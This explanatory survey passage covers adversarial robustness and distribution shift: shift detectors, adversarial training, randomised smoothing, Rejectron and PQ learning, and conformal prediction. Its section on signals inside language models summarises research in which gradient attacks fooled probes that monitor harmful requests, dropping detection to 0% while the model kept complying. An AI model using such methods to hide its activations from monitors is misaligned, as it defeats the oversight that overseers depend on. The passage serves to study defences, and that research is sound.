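The test is designed to detect any difference in the properties it measures, including an accidental one. To see whether it could tell accidental from adversarial shift, the researchers used CIFAR-10.1, a later set of clean test images for the same task. The two component scores wrongly flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of these clean batches. When the researchers raised the thresholds to flag only 1% of them, the scores still caught over 99% of adversarial batches. But the experiment used plain PGD attacks that were not adapted to the detector. It did not test attacks that also lower the detector's score, which makes an adversarial batch look more like an accidental shift. Many accidental shifts are also larger than the one between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1.

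Attackers can also hide altered images among clean ones. The table shows how often USAD raised an alarm under ordinary PGD with changes of up to 8/255.

| Adversarial share of the batch | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | – | 6.1% | 6.7% |

At 1% or 2%, the alarm rate is hardly above the 5% expected for clean batches. Judging single images doesn't solve this either. Zhou and colleagues point out that a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 50 false alarms in 1,000 queries, while a 1% share of adversarial inputs amounts to only ten images. During the search phase of the test-set attack, no such detector can find anything unusual, because every image still comes from P.

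### Signals inside language models

Diers and Pigorsch write that a model cannot signal to its user that an input belongs to an unknown class. An ordinary classifier has no output for this, but its activations, the values it computes between input and output, may still contain information about whether the class is unknown. Researchers have looked for such information in language models.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions were good and partly carried over to new kinds of task, though they were less well calibrated there. They also estimate whether a model can answer a question, which is different from whether the question comes from P. A model may be unable to answer an ordinary question about an obscure person but able to answer a familiar question in a strange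 encoding.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, came closer to finding a signal of familiarity. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that distinguish people, films and other entities the model can recall facts about from those it cannot. By changing the activations along these directions, they could also make the model refuse questions about entities it could recall, or invent facts about ones it could not.

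*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write.

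A model's activations can contain information that its answer doesn't reflect, and developers can use that information to detect errors. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict the model's errors. In some cases, the activations contained information about the correct answer but the model consistently gave a wrong one. The probes also failed to generalise across datasets, much as detectors trained on one set of unfamiliar images can fail on another. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was writing. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a slower method that checks whether several sampled answers agree in meaning.

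None of those results shows that the signal survives when an attacker tries to suppress it. An attacker can use a probe's gradient to search for an input that produces both the desired output and a harmless probe score, just as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) did this to probes trained to recognise harmful requests. Their attacks often cut the detection rate from 100% to 0% while the model still complied 90% of the time. OOD detectors applied to the activations were also vulnerable. On a harder task, writing database queries, hiding the signal also made the model perform worse.

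## How much does training on worst-case inputs restore?

Adversarial training is meant to make the classifier itself harder to fool. An ordinary training step lowers the loss on a batch of examples from P. An adversarial training step first alters each example to raise the loss as far as the perturbation budget allows, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples.

### One training step

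Madry and colleagues (2017) gave the method its usual form, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, restate. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) from P of [ maximum over changes η of size at most ε of loss(f_θ(x + η), y) ].

This is called a min–max problem. The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets and the developer solves the minimum outside. Because the maximum depends on θ, the attacker in this formula adapts to the model.

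For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and use batches of at least 1,024 images. One training step works like this:

1. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each moving every value by 2/255 within the 8/255 budget.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss.

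Holding the altered images fixed while updating the weights is valid if the search found the single worst change, because the worst-case loss then has the same gradient as the loss at that change. Ten steps of PGD only approximate the worst change. The search starts again for every batch because the weights have changed. If developers computed the altered images once and reused them, the network could learn to handle those images and remain vulnerable to new ones.

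This search makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. They use a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on clean images to a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

### From altered inputs to altered distributions

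Adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which drops the assumption that Q = P and assumes only that Q is close to P. It looks for the model that minimises

maximum over distributions Q within distance ρ of P of [ average loss over (x, y) from Q ].

The developer chooses ρ and the distance measure. Adversarial training corresponds to a measure that counts Q as within ε of P if moving each input from P by at most ε, without changing its label, can produce Q. The worst such Q replaces every input with the version within ε that has the highest loss. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on this Q.

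Other distances protect against other shifts. Suppose no input may be more than w times as likely under Q as under P. The worst Q then concentrates on the fraction 1/w of P where the loss is highest, so with w = 3 the developer minimises the average loss on the hardest third of the data. This helps with photographs that are rare in P, such as black cats at night, but doesn't protect against small perturbations that produce inputs outside the support of P.

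A third option limits the average distance that inputs move instead of the maximum. If the average limit is 8/255, an attacker could leave nine images in ten unchanged and alter the tenth by 80/255. A guarantee over a larger set of distributions is stronger but harder to achieve. If w is 50 and the model's error rate is 2%, the set includes the distribution made up entirely of the model's errors.

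### What part of the IID guarantee returns

Hoeffding's bound also applies to robust error. For a fixed model, let Z_i be 1 if some change within the budget makes the model err on test image i, and 0 otherwise. If the test images are independent draws from P, the Z_i are also independent and identically distributed, so the bound holds for their average. With 10,000 images, the measured robust error is within 1.36 percentage points of the true robust error with 95% confidence, the same margin as for ordinary error.

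The guarantee covers only starting images drawn from P and changes inside the chosen set. It does not cover a change of 9/255, a rotated photograph, or the test-set attack, in which the attacker chooses the starting image.

Nobody can try every change, so the bound applies only to the model's accuracy against one particular attack procedure. The true robust accuracy may be lower.

Learning a robust model is harder than testing one. For a finite list of k candidates, the earlier bound with ln(2k/δ) still holds because robust error is an average of zeros and ones. For infinite sets of candidates, Montasser (2023) proved in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that choosing the candidate with the lowest robust error on the training data can fail badly, even where ordinary training would succeed. In some cases, every procedure that returns one of the candidates fails. Montasser's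 remedy trains several models on subsets of the data, chosen one after another, and takes a majority vote, which works because it need not match any single candidate. The failures rule out a general guarantee like the one for ordinary learning, but they occur in mathematical constructions and do not show that adversarial training fails on photographs.

### Robust accuracy so far

The table shows progress on the RobustBench leaderboard. The first two rows come from the version published in late 2020, and the recent figures come from the tables in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) as of May 2026.

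| Benchmark and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader in May 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 from 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader in May 2026 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Normally trained networks score 0% on both benchmarks, so adversarial training helps a great deal. But progress has slowed. Bartoldson and colleagues published the leading CIFAR-10 network in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. On ImageNet, the top model leads the next by 0.12 percentage points, which is six images if the test used 5,000, as in RobustBench's instructions.

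Much of the improvement came from more data. In 2020, one research group trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without additional images. The additional images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the current leader trained on 300 million images from an image generator, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

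Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether further scaling would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays. Both B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

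This estimate extrapolates to about a billion times the computation used for the current leader, so the exact figures are not very reliable. It also assumes the same training method and type of network. Bartoldson and colleagues say that progress requires better algorithms and architectures, not only more scale.

Part of the gap may come from the test itself. In a small study, the researchers showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and they estimated that human accuracy under attack would also be about 90%. In roughly one attacked image in ten, the original label no longer described the picture well. An attack on a robust network often has to add visible evidence for another class, and in these cases it added enough to mislead people. If the estimate is right, networks shouldn't be expected to reach 100% at this budget, but the leading network is still about 16 points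 below human accuracy.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on features that are useful but fragile. In a made-up example with two classes, one strong input value averages 0.3 for the first class and −0.3 for the second, while each of 3,072 weak values averages 0.01 and −0.01. All the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The best classifier for unaltered inputs uses all of them and is right 99.4% of the time, because the random variation in the weak values mostly cancels out.

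Suppose an attacker can change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. That is three times the average of a weak value, so the attacker can make all the weak values point to the wrong class, and accuracy drops to almost zero. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 88.5% of the time without an attack and 85.9% with one. Adversarial training leads to this second classifier, which is about 11 points less accurate than the first on clean inputs.

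For real networks, the loss in clean accuracy from robust training depends on which normally trained network is the baseline. RobustBench's normally trained CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, only 1.1 points above the robust leader. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones, reports that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%. The robust leader makes more than 12 times as many errors on unaltered images as that model, so a test-set attacker needs about 16 attempts on average instead of 200.

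The best ordinary models also have better architectures, so it is fairer to compare models with the same architecture. Where Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ordinary models' figures come from other projects with their own training recipes. Many robust models also had more training data than these baselines, which could make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is.

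*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) compares normal and PGD training of the same network on CIFAR-100. Normal training took 4.9 hours and gave 78.89% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. PGD training took 24.2 hours and gave 58.56% on clean images and 25.70% under attack. The paper also proposes a modified loss and adds it to seven training methods. The new loss raised accuracy under attack for six of them but lowered clean accuracy for all seven.

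Other evidence suggests that clean and robust accuracy can improve together. The leaders in the table improved on both measures over the years, and the additional images in 2020 raised both. On the CIFAR-100 network, TRADES beat plain PGD training on both, with 61.14% clean and 27.17% robust accuracy, though training took 40.5 hours. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. People also manage to be both accurate and robust. The made-up example proves that a conflict can exist for some distributions, but it doesn't show how much of the gap on photographs is unavoidable.

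### Changes outside the training set

Training against one set of changes gives no guarantee for another. Training with a limit of 8/255 per value, for example, doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a far larger change. Researchers have also found new ways to beat Go programs trained against earlier attacks. Croce and colleagues cite studies in which robustness to small perturbations carried over to unfamiliar ones. But even in the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined, the inputs confidently assigned to a class occupied a region with far more dimensions than the photographs of that class.

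The results are also mixed for accidental shifts. Croce and colleagues tested one ordinary and three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and the others got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Averaged over all the kinds of corruption in the benchmark, however, two adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one. The ordinary network scored 73.46%, a larger one trained against changes of up to 8/255 scored 82.82%, and another of that larger design trained against a Euclidean budget scored 88.23%. On corrupted ImageNet images, an adversarially trained network scored 36.09%, slightly below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50. The networks also differ in size and training data, so these averages don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

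Another kind of accidental shift affects features that only happen to correlate with the label. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds, the background usually matches the type of bird, and a network that relies on the background fails on a water bird photographed on land. Earlier work found that adversarial training can increase this reliance. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) show that adversarial training can also reduce it, depending on how strongly the background correlates with the label and how easy each feature is to recognise.

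A simple calculation, not from their paper, illustrates both cases. Suppose the bird provides evidence of size 1 for the correct label, and the background provides evidence of size 1 for whichever label it matches. If the background matches the correct label in 75% of photographs, its average contribution is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An attack that can change each feature by 0.3 lowers the bird's contribution to 0.7 and the background's to 0.2. The background's contribution falls from half of the bird's to less than a third, so a classifier trained on the attacked data relies on the background less.

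Now suppose the background matches in 95% of photographs and provides evidence of size 2. Its average contribution falls from 1.8 to 1.5, while the bird's again falls from 1 to 0.7. The ratio of the background's contribution to the bird's rises from 1.8 to 2.1, so the classifier relies more on the background.

Wang and colleagues proved their results for linear classifiers trained on adversarial examples generated using another classifier. Experiments with standard adversarial training agreed, but they used artificial data built to match the theory. The paper explains how the effect can go in either direction but does not establish which is more common in real photographs.

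### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can seem to work only because it disrupts the attack used to test it. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the network. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then raise a pixel from 12 to 20. The program rounds 12 to 0 and 20 to 32, so it turns a change of 8 into a change of 32.

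Many published defences failed once researchers tested them properly. In RobustBench's table from late 2020, four had a robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%, including two that major conferences had accepted. RobustBench now excludes three kinds of defence that often only make adversarial inputs harder to find: those that have generally zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation during prediction. For the remaining models, Croce and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of attacks mostly measures robustness accurately enough. The measured accuracy still depends on which attack is used. On 50 test images, one adversarially trained model had 58% accuracy under simple PGD but 52% under two stronger attacks.

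The leaderboard also accepts lower scores that researchers obtain with attacks designed for a particular model. This may explain why Bunzel and RobustBench differ on MeanSparse, a modified version of an adversarially trained network. Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% and ranks it first on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists 73.10% and ranks it second.

The same caution applies to language models. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), giving the attacker or the defender more computing power could drastically change the results of an evaluation.

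### A guarantee from random noise

Attacks can only show that a model is less robust than its developers hoped. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, instead proves that no small change to the input can alter a particular answer. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

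Let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy "cat", and suppose p is above one half. The answer then stays "cat" for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64.

The proof considers the set of all inputs that the network labels "cat". Noise around the original image lands in this set with probability p. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the noise moves with it and may land in the set less often. Among all sets with probability p around the original, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at a right angle to the attacker's change, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Such a boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image and σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the altered one.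 The probability of "cat" after the change is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, it is still at least 75% after a change of length 0.3, and it cannot fall below 50% until the length reaches 0.64.

The same formula gave the approximate distance from a clean image to an ordinary network's nearest error, but only if the boundary was roughly flat. Here the boundary can have any shape, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the network itself.

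The defender has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. This sample satisfies the IID assumption however the attacker chose the image, because the defender's computer draws the noise. Suppose 930 of 1,000 copies are classified as "cat". By Hoeffding's inequality, p is at least 0.871 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.57. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the best possible bound on p is 0.993 and the radius is only 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91.

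Each certified answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but the network has to recognise noisier images, so p tends to fall.

A radius of 0.64 is also small compared with the usual budgets. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of about three brightness steps per value, and less than half a step for a 224-by-224-pixel image. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give 99.975% of noisy copies the same label.

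The certificate doesn't cover changes with a large Euclidean norm, even ones that look harmless, such as shifting a striped picture by one pixel. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the network labels most noisy copies of a dog photograph "cat", smoothing certifies the wrong answer. It can also certify a wrong answer for an image of static, which an attacker can submit unaltered.

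## What can be guaranteed if the model may abstain?

Out-of-distribution detectors are heuristics that often fail against an attacker who knows about them. A selective classifier also withholds some answers, but in some settings there are proven limits on both how often it errs and how often it refuses. It consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs, and it abstains on, or rejects, any input outside S.

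*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such guarantees that hold no matter how the test inputs differ from the training data. It assumes that a fixed rule f determines the correct labels under both P and Q, and that f belongs to a known class of candidate rules with limited VC dimension.

### Learning an interval

Without abstention, no guarantee is possible. If the training distribution P produces only one input, the training examples give no information about any other input, and an attacker can send one that the classifier misclassifies. An attacker can also repeat a single mistake, as in the test-set attack.

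Allowing the classifier to abstain is not enough either. If it fixes in advance the set S of inputs it will classify, it must be right on every input in S, because an attacker can repeat any mistake it makes there. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which this can force the classifier to reject almost every input. Each input is a number, and its label is positive if it lies between two unknown limits and negative otherwise.

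Suppose the positive training examples range from 4 to 6, and the nearest negative ones are at 3 and 8. Everything from 4 to 6 must be positive, and everything up to 3 or from 8 onwards must be negative. The classifier can reject inputs in the two gaps, from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 8, and never make a mistake. It also rarely rejects inputs from P. A fresh example falls in a gap only if it is the outermost positive or the nearest negative on its side. At most four of the n + 1 examples fit that description, so the probability of rejection is at most 4/(n + 1).

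Now suppose all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie between any two neighbouring examples, so a classifier that must never err has to reject every number it has not already seen. If the classifier can also see the unlabelled test inputs, it can instead reject only the gaps between neighbouring training examples that hold more than k test inputs, and answer "negative" everywhere else. It then makes at most k errors, because the interval contains no training example and so fits inside a single gap.

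With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, the classifier errs on at most 1% of the test inputs. At most 99 of the 10,001 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs, so the classifier rejects about 1% of P if those gaps are of average size. An attacker who knows P and fills the widest gaps can raise the rejected share to about 5.6%, by a calculation that is not in the paper.

### PQ learning

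Goldwasser and colleagues call the general task PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns h and S. For any P, any Q and any rule f in the class, it must achieve

(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it accepts and mislabels) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The second term counts errors as a share of all inputs from Q. If the classifier rejects 98% of Q and mislabels 1%, it can satisfy the definition with a small ε even though half of its answers are wrong.

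The definition limits rejections on P because no limit on Q is possible in general. If Q produces only inputs that P never does, the classifier may have no basis for answering any of them. The total variation bound on errors also applies to rejections, however, with the set of rejected inputs in place of the set of errors:

share of Q rejected ≤ share of P rejected + TV(P, Q).

If the classifier rejects 1% of P and the distance is 0.05, it rejects at most 6% of Q. For the company that sells its classifier in only one of fifty towns, the distance is 0.98 and this bound is useless. The bound that uses the ratio w can still help, since it limits the share of Q rejected to w times the share of P rejected. If w = 50 and the classifier rejects 0.1% of P, it rejects at most 5% of that town's photographs.

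### Rejectron

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, uses ordinary empirical risk minimisation as a building block:

1. Train h on the labelled examples. Since f is one of the candidates, h makes no errors on them.
2. Among the candidates that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted. Call it c.
3. If the accepted inputs on which c and h disagree make up no more than a share ε of the whole test set, stop.
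4. Otherwise, reject every possible input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

To find c, the algorithm builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labeled as h labels it, and one copy of each accepted test input, with the opposite label. A candidate that disagrees with h on even one training example then makes more errors there than it could avoid on all the test inputs together. If the candidates are intervals and all training examples are negative, h can answer "negative" everywhere. Each c is then an interval that fits between two training examples and covers a cluster of test inputs.

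The algorithm limits errors because f agrees with h on all the training examples. If the accepted inputs that h mislabelled made up more than a fraction ε of the whole test set, f would qualify as c and the algorithm could not stop.

The algorithm limits rejections on P because it never rejects a training example. It finishes within 1/ε rounds, since each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. The rejected region therefore depends on a small number of candidates from a limited class. Such a region is unlikely to contain many fresh inputs from P but no training examples.

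Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwriting, with 56,000 training images of eight lower-case letters. They built two test sets of 48,000 images each, with half of each set drawn from P. The rest of the first set consisted of capitals, while the rest of the second imitated the test-set attack. For each letter, the attack used 3,000 copies of one image that the classifier got wrong, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

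The experiments used a simplified version of Rejectron with a single round. A second classifier was trained to tell training images from test images, and the system rejected any image that looked too much like a test image. With a suitable threshold, the system rejected few images from P and made few errors on the images it accepted in both test sets.

SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from P alone when to abstain, had an error rate of only 0.81% on the set with capitals. Its reported error rate on the set with repeated mistakes was 76.78%. That is too high for a set in which half the images are ordinary letters, so the figure may describe only the altered half. The attack was easy to notice because it consisted of eight images with thousands of near-copies each. The experiment did not include an attacker who collects many different mistakes.

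### The price of allowing any Q

When Q = P and some candidate is perfect, ordinary learning achieves an error of about d/n, where d is the VC dimension. For PQ learning, the figure is about √(d/n). If d = 10 and n = 10,000, and we ignore constants and logarithms, this is about 0.03 for PQ learning and 0.001 for ordinary learning.

The interval example shows where the square root comes from. The classifier errs on up to k of the n test inputs, a share of k/n. Up to n/k gaps can be crowded enough to reject, and together they contain about 1/k of P. A larger k means fewer rejections but more errors. Both shares equal 1/√n when k = √n. For some classes, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

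The constants and logarithms matter in practice. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's upper bounds for Rejectron are 29% of P rejected and 57% of Q mislabeled. Lowering these bounds to 3% and 6% takes about 1.3 million training examples and as many test inputs.

The guarantee also weakens if no candidate is perfect. Suppose the best one has an error rate of η on both P and Q. Then no algorithm can guarantee in general that the rejection rate on P and the error rate on Q will both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

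### An attacker who sees the classifier

In PQ learning, Q is fixed before training. Whoever chooses it may know f, P and the algorithm, but not the training sample or h. In return, the guarantee covers future inputs from Q as well as those the learner has seen.

Goldwasser and colleagues separately analyse a stronger attacker. The learner first trains h. Then n genuine test inputs arrive from P, and the attacker, who knows h and everything else, replaces any number of them with anything. The learner chooses S only after that. Whatever the attacker does, with high probability Rejectron mislabels at most a share ε of the altered batch and rejects at most a share ε of the genuine inputs.

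Suppose the batch has 10,000 inputs, the attacker replaces 3,000 of them, and ε is 1%. The system then gives at most 100 wrong answers. It also rejects at most 100 of the 7,000 untouched inputs, so it rejects at most 3,100 inputs in total.

This attacker can even work out which S a given batch will lead to. The guarantee holds because the learner chooses S after the attacker submits the batch, so it covers only that batch. If the attacker studies S and then sends new inputs, the learner has to choose S again. A service that must answer immediately can still run the algorithm later. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter for offensive images could run it daily, flag the rejected images for inspection, and block those that turn out to be offensive.

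### Rejecting the whole test set

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), a framework from 2024, lets the learner reject an entire test set. The learner must accept if Q = P, and whenever it accepts, its error on Q must be at most ε. Each requirement may fail with a small probability. TDS learning looks easier than PQ learning because the learner doesn't have to decide which inputs are suspicious.

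In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that PQ learning and TDS learning are computationally equivalent when the learner can assume nothing about P. Researchers already knew how to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner, and the new proof shows how to turn a TDS learner into a PQ learner.

The system first runs the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, the system answers every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished a batch of m inputs from Q from a batch of the same size from P. If we replace the inputs in the P batch one at a time with inputs from Q, the probability of acceptance falls over the m steps, so some step must account for at least 1/m of the fall. That step changes only one input, so it provides a test that can tell whether a single input came from P or Q slightly better than chance.

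The algorithm uses many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions, and runs the TDS learner again within each. It uses the learner's classifier in regions where the learner accepts. It abstains where inputs are far more common under Q than under P, which adds few rejections on P. It can give any answer where inputs are far more common under P, because such inputs are rare under Q.

This equivalence implies that TDS learning is probably intractable even for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary between two classes. Efficient algorithms can learn a halfspace from IID examples with perfect labels. But earlier work showed that PQ learning of halfspaces to within ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for an intersection of even two. The equivalence means that TDS learning has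 the same difficulty, probably even if every input lies some distance from the boundary.

Rejectron needs relatively few examples to learn a halfspace, but computing time is the obstacle. To find c, it has to minimise errors on an artificial dataset even when no halfspace fits it perfectly, and researchers know of no efficient way to do this in general.

Klivans and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the learner ask for the correct label of any input it likes before the test set arrives. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, the learner draws random points in all directions, asks for their labels, reverses the sign of the points with negative labels, and averages the results. The average is a vector almost perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives an estimate of the boundary. If this estimate is off by at most γ/3, the learner can safely label any input of length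 1 that lies at least 2γ/3 from the estimated boundary.

Many training inputs may lie closer than that, so the algorithm first applies a transformation that moves a reasonable share of them away from the boundary. It labels those and repeats this on the rest until few remain. It needs no unlabelled inputs from Q and, with high probability, makes no errors on the inputs it accepts. For images, though, such queries could involve asking people whether random static shows a cat or a dog.

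Another way to avoid the hardness result is to assume that P has a known, regular shape. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives the first efficient PQ learners for several classes, including halfspaces, when P is a distribution such as a Gaussian.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster algorithm for such learning for several classes. It repeatedly finds and rejects regions where test inputs are disproportionately common. For one of these classes, logical formulas that join groups of ANDs with ORs, the running time is a power of d, the number of yes-or-no inputs. The algorithm reduces the exponent from about √s to about (log s)², where s is the size of the formula. The error guarantee is still much weaker when no candidate is perfect.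 If the best candidate errs on 1% of P and the learner may reject 10% of P, the limit on errors under Q can rise by 20 percentage points.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to systems that act over many steps, such as a car that has learned to drive on dry roads and meets a blizzard. The learner sees an expert's actions in the training environment, but in the new one it sees only the situations the expert passed through. It chooses several policies that fit the demonstrations equally well, follows one, and stops as soon as another would act differently. Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would require the number of demonstrations to grow with H², a factor of 10,000 for 100 steps. The new method avoids this factor for deterministic policies, provided the total loss a run can incur does not grow with H.

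### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Developers set aside n labelled calibration examples that the model has not trained on. They score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its correct label. To include the correct label with probability 1 − α, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If this score is q, the system returns, for a new input, every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

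With n = 500 and α = 0.1, developers take the 451st score. If that score is 0.9, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 10%. For the earlier image, with probabilities of 86.7% for cat, 11.7% for dog and 1.6% for truck, it returns "cat" and "dog".

The set contains the correct label with probability at least 90%, however bad the model is, though a bad model produces larger sets. The proof requires only that the new example and the 500 calibration examples be exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption than IID. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the order, so it is among the first 451 with probability 451/501, or 90.02%.

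This guarantee is an average, so all the failures may fall on one kind of input. A developer could have the model abstain whenever the set has more than one label, but the 90% guarantee would not then apply to the single-label answers alone. An attacker who chooses the input also breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee requires. If the model labels an image of static "cat" with 99.99% confidence, the set contains only "cat", so the model would not abstain.

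Weighting can restore the 90% guarantee when the covariate shift is known. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model for MRI scans that is calibrated on half infants and half adults, then used on a population of 5% infants and 95% adults. Each calibration score is weighted by Q(x)/P(x), where P is the calibration distribution and Q is the new one, so an infant's weight is 0.1 and an adult's is 1.9. The new input is weighted in the same way. If it is far more likely under Q than under P, its weight exceeds that of all the calibration examples combined, and the prediction set grows to include every label, which amounts to an abstention.

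Developers have to know the ratio to do this, and an attacker can change it. If the shift is unknown and the calibration examples are weighted equally, coverage falls by at most about twice the average total variation distance between those examples and the new one. At a distance of 0.05, coverage is still at least 80%. The test-set attack has a distance of 0.98, which is too large for any guarantee.

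### Deep networks

Conformal prediction works with any network as long as exchangeability holds. The guarantees for PQ learning are much harder to apply to deep networks. For a VC dimension d of one million, reducing √(d/n) to 0.03 takes about n = 1.1 billion labelled examples, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Rejectron also relies on a limited set of candidates, but large networks can fit almost any labels on a moderate number of images. Even if all the test images came from P, some network could therefore agree with h on every training image and disagree with it on nearly every test image, and Rejectron would then reject them all.

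The handwriting experiment avoided this by using a simplified algorithm, but that algorithm has no useful guarantee for neural networks. It depends on a classifier that distinguishes training images from test images, and an attacker could try to fool that classifier too.

### Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker may want a system to abstain. If a spam filter delivers every message it can't classify, an abstention is as useful to a spammer as an error. If people review the rejected inputs, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers. In the batch of 10,000 with 3,000 replaced inputs, they might have to check 3,100.

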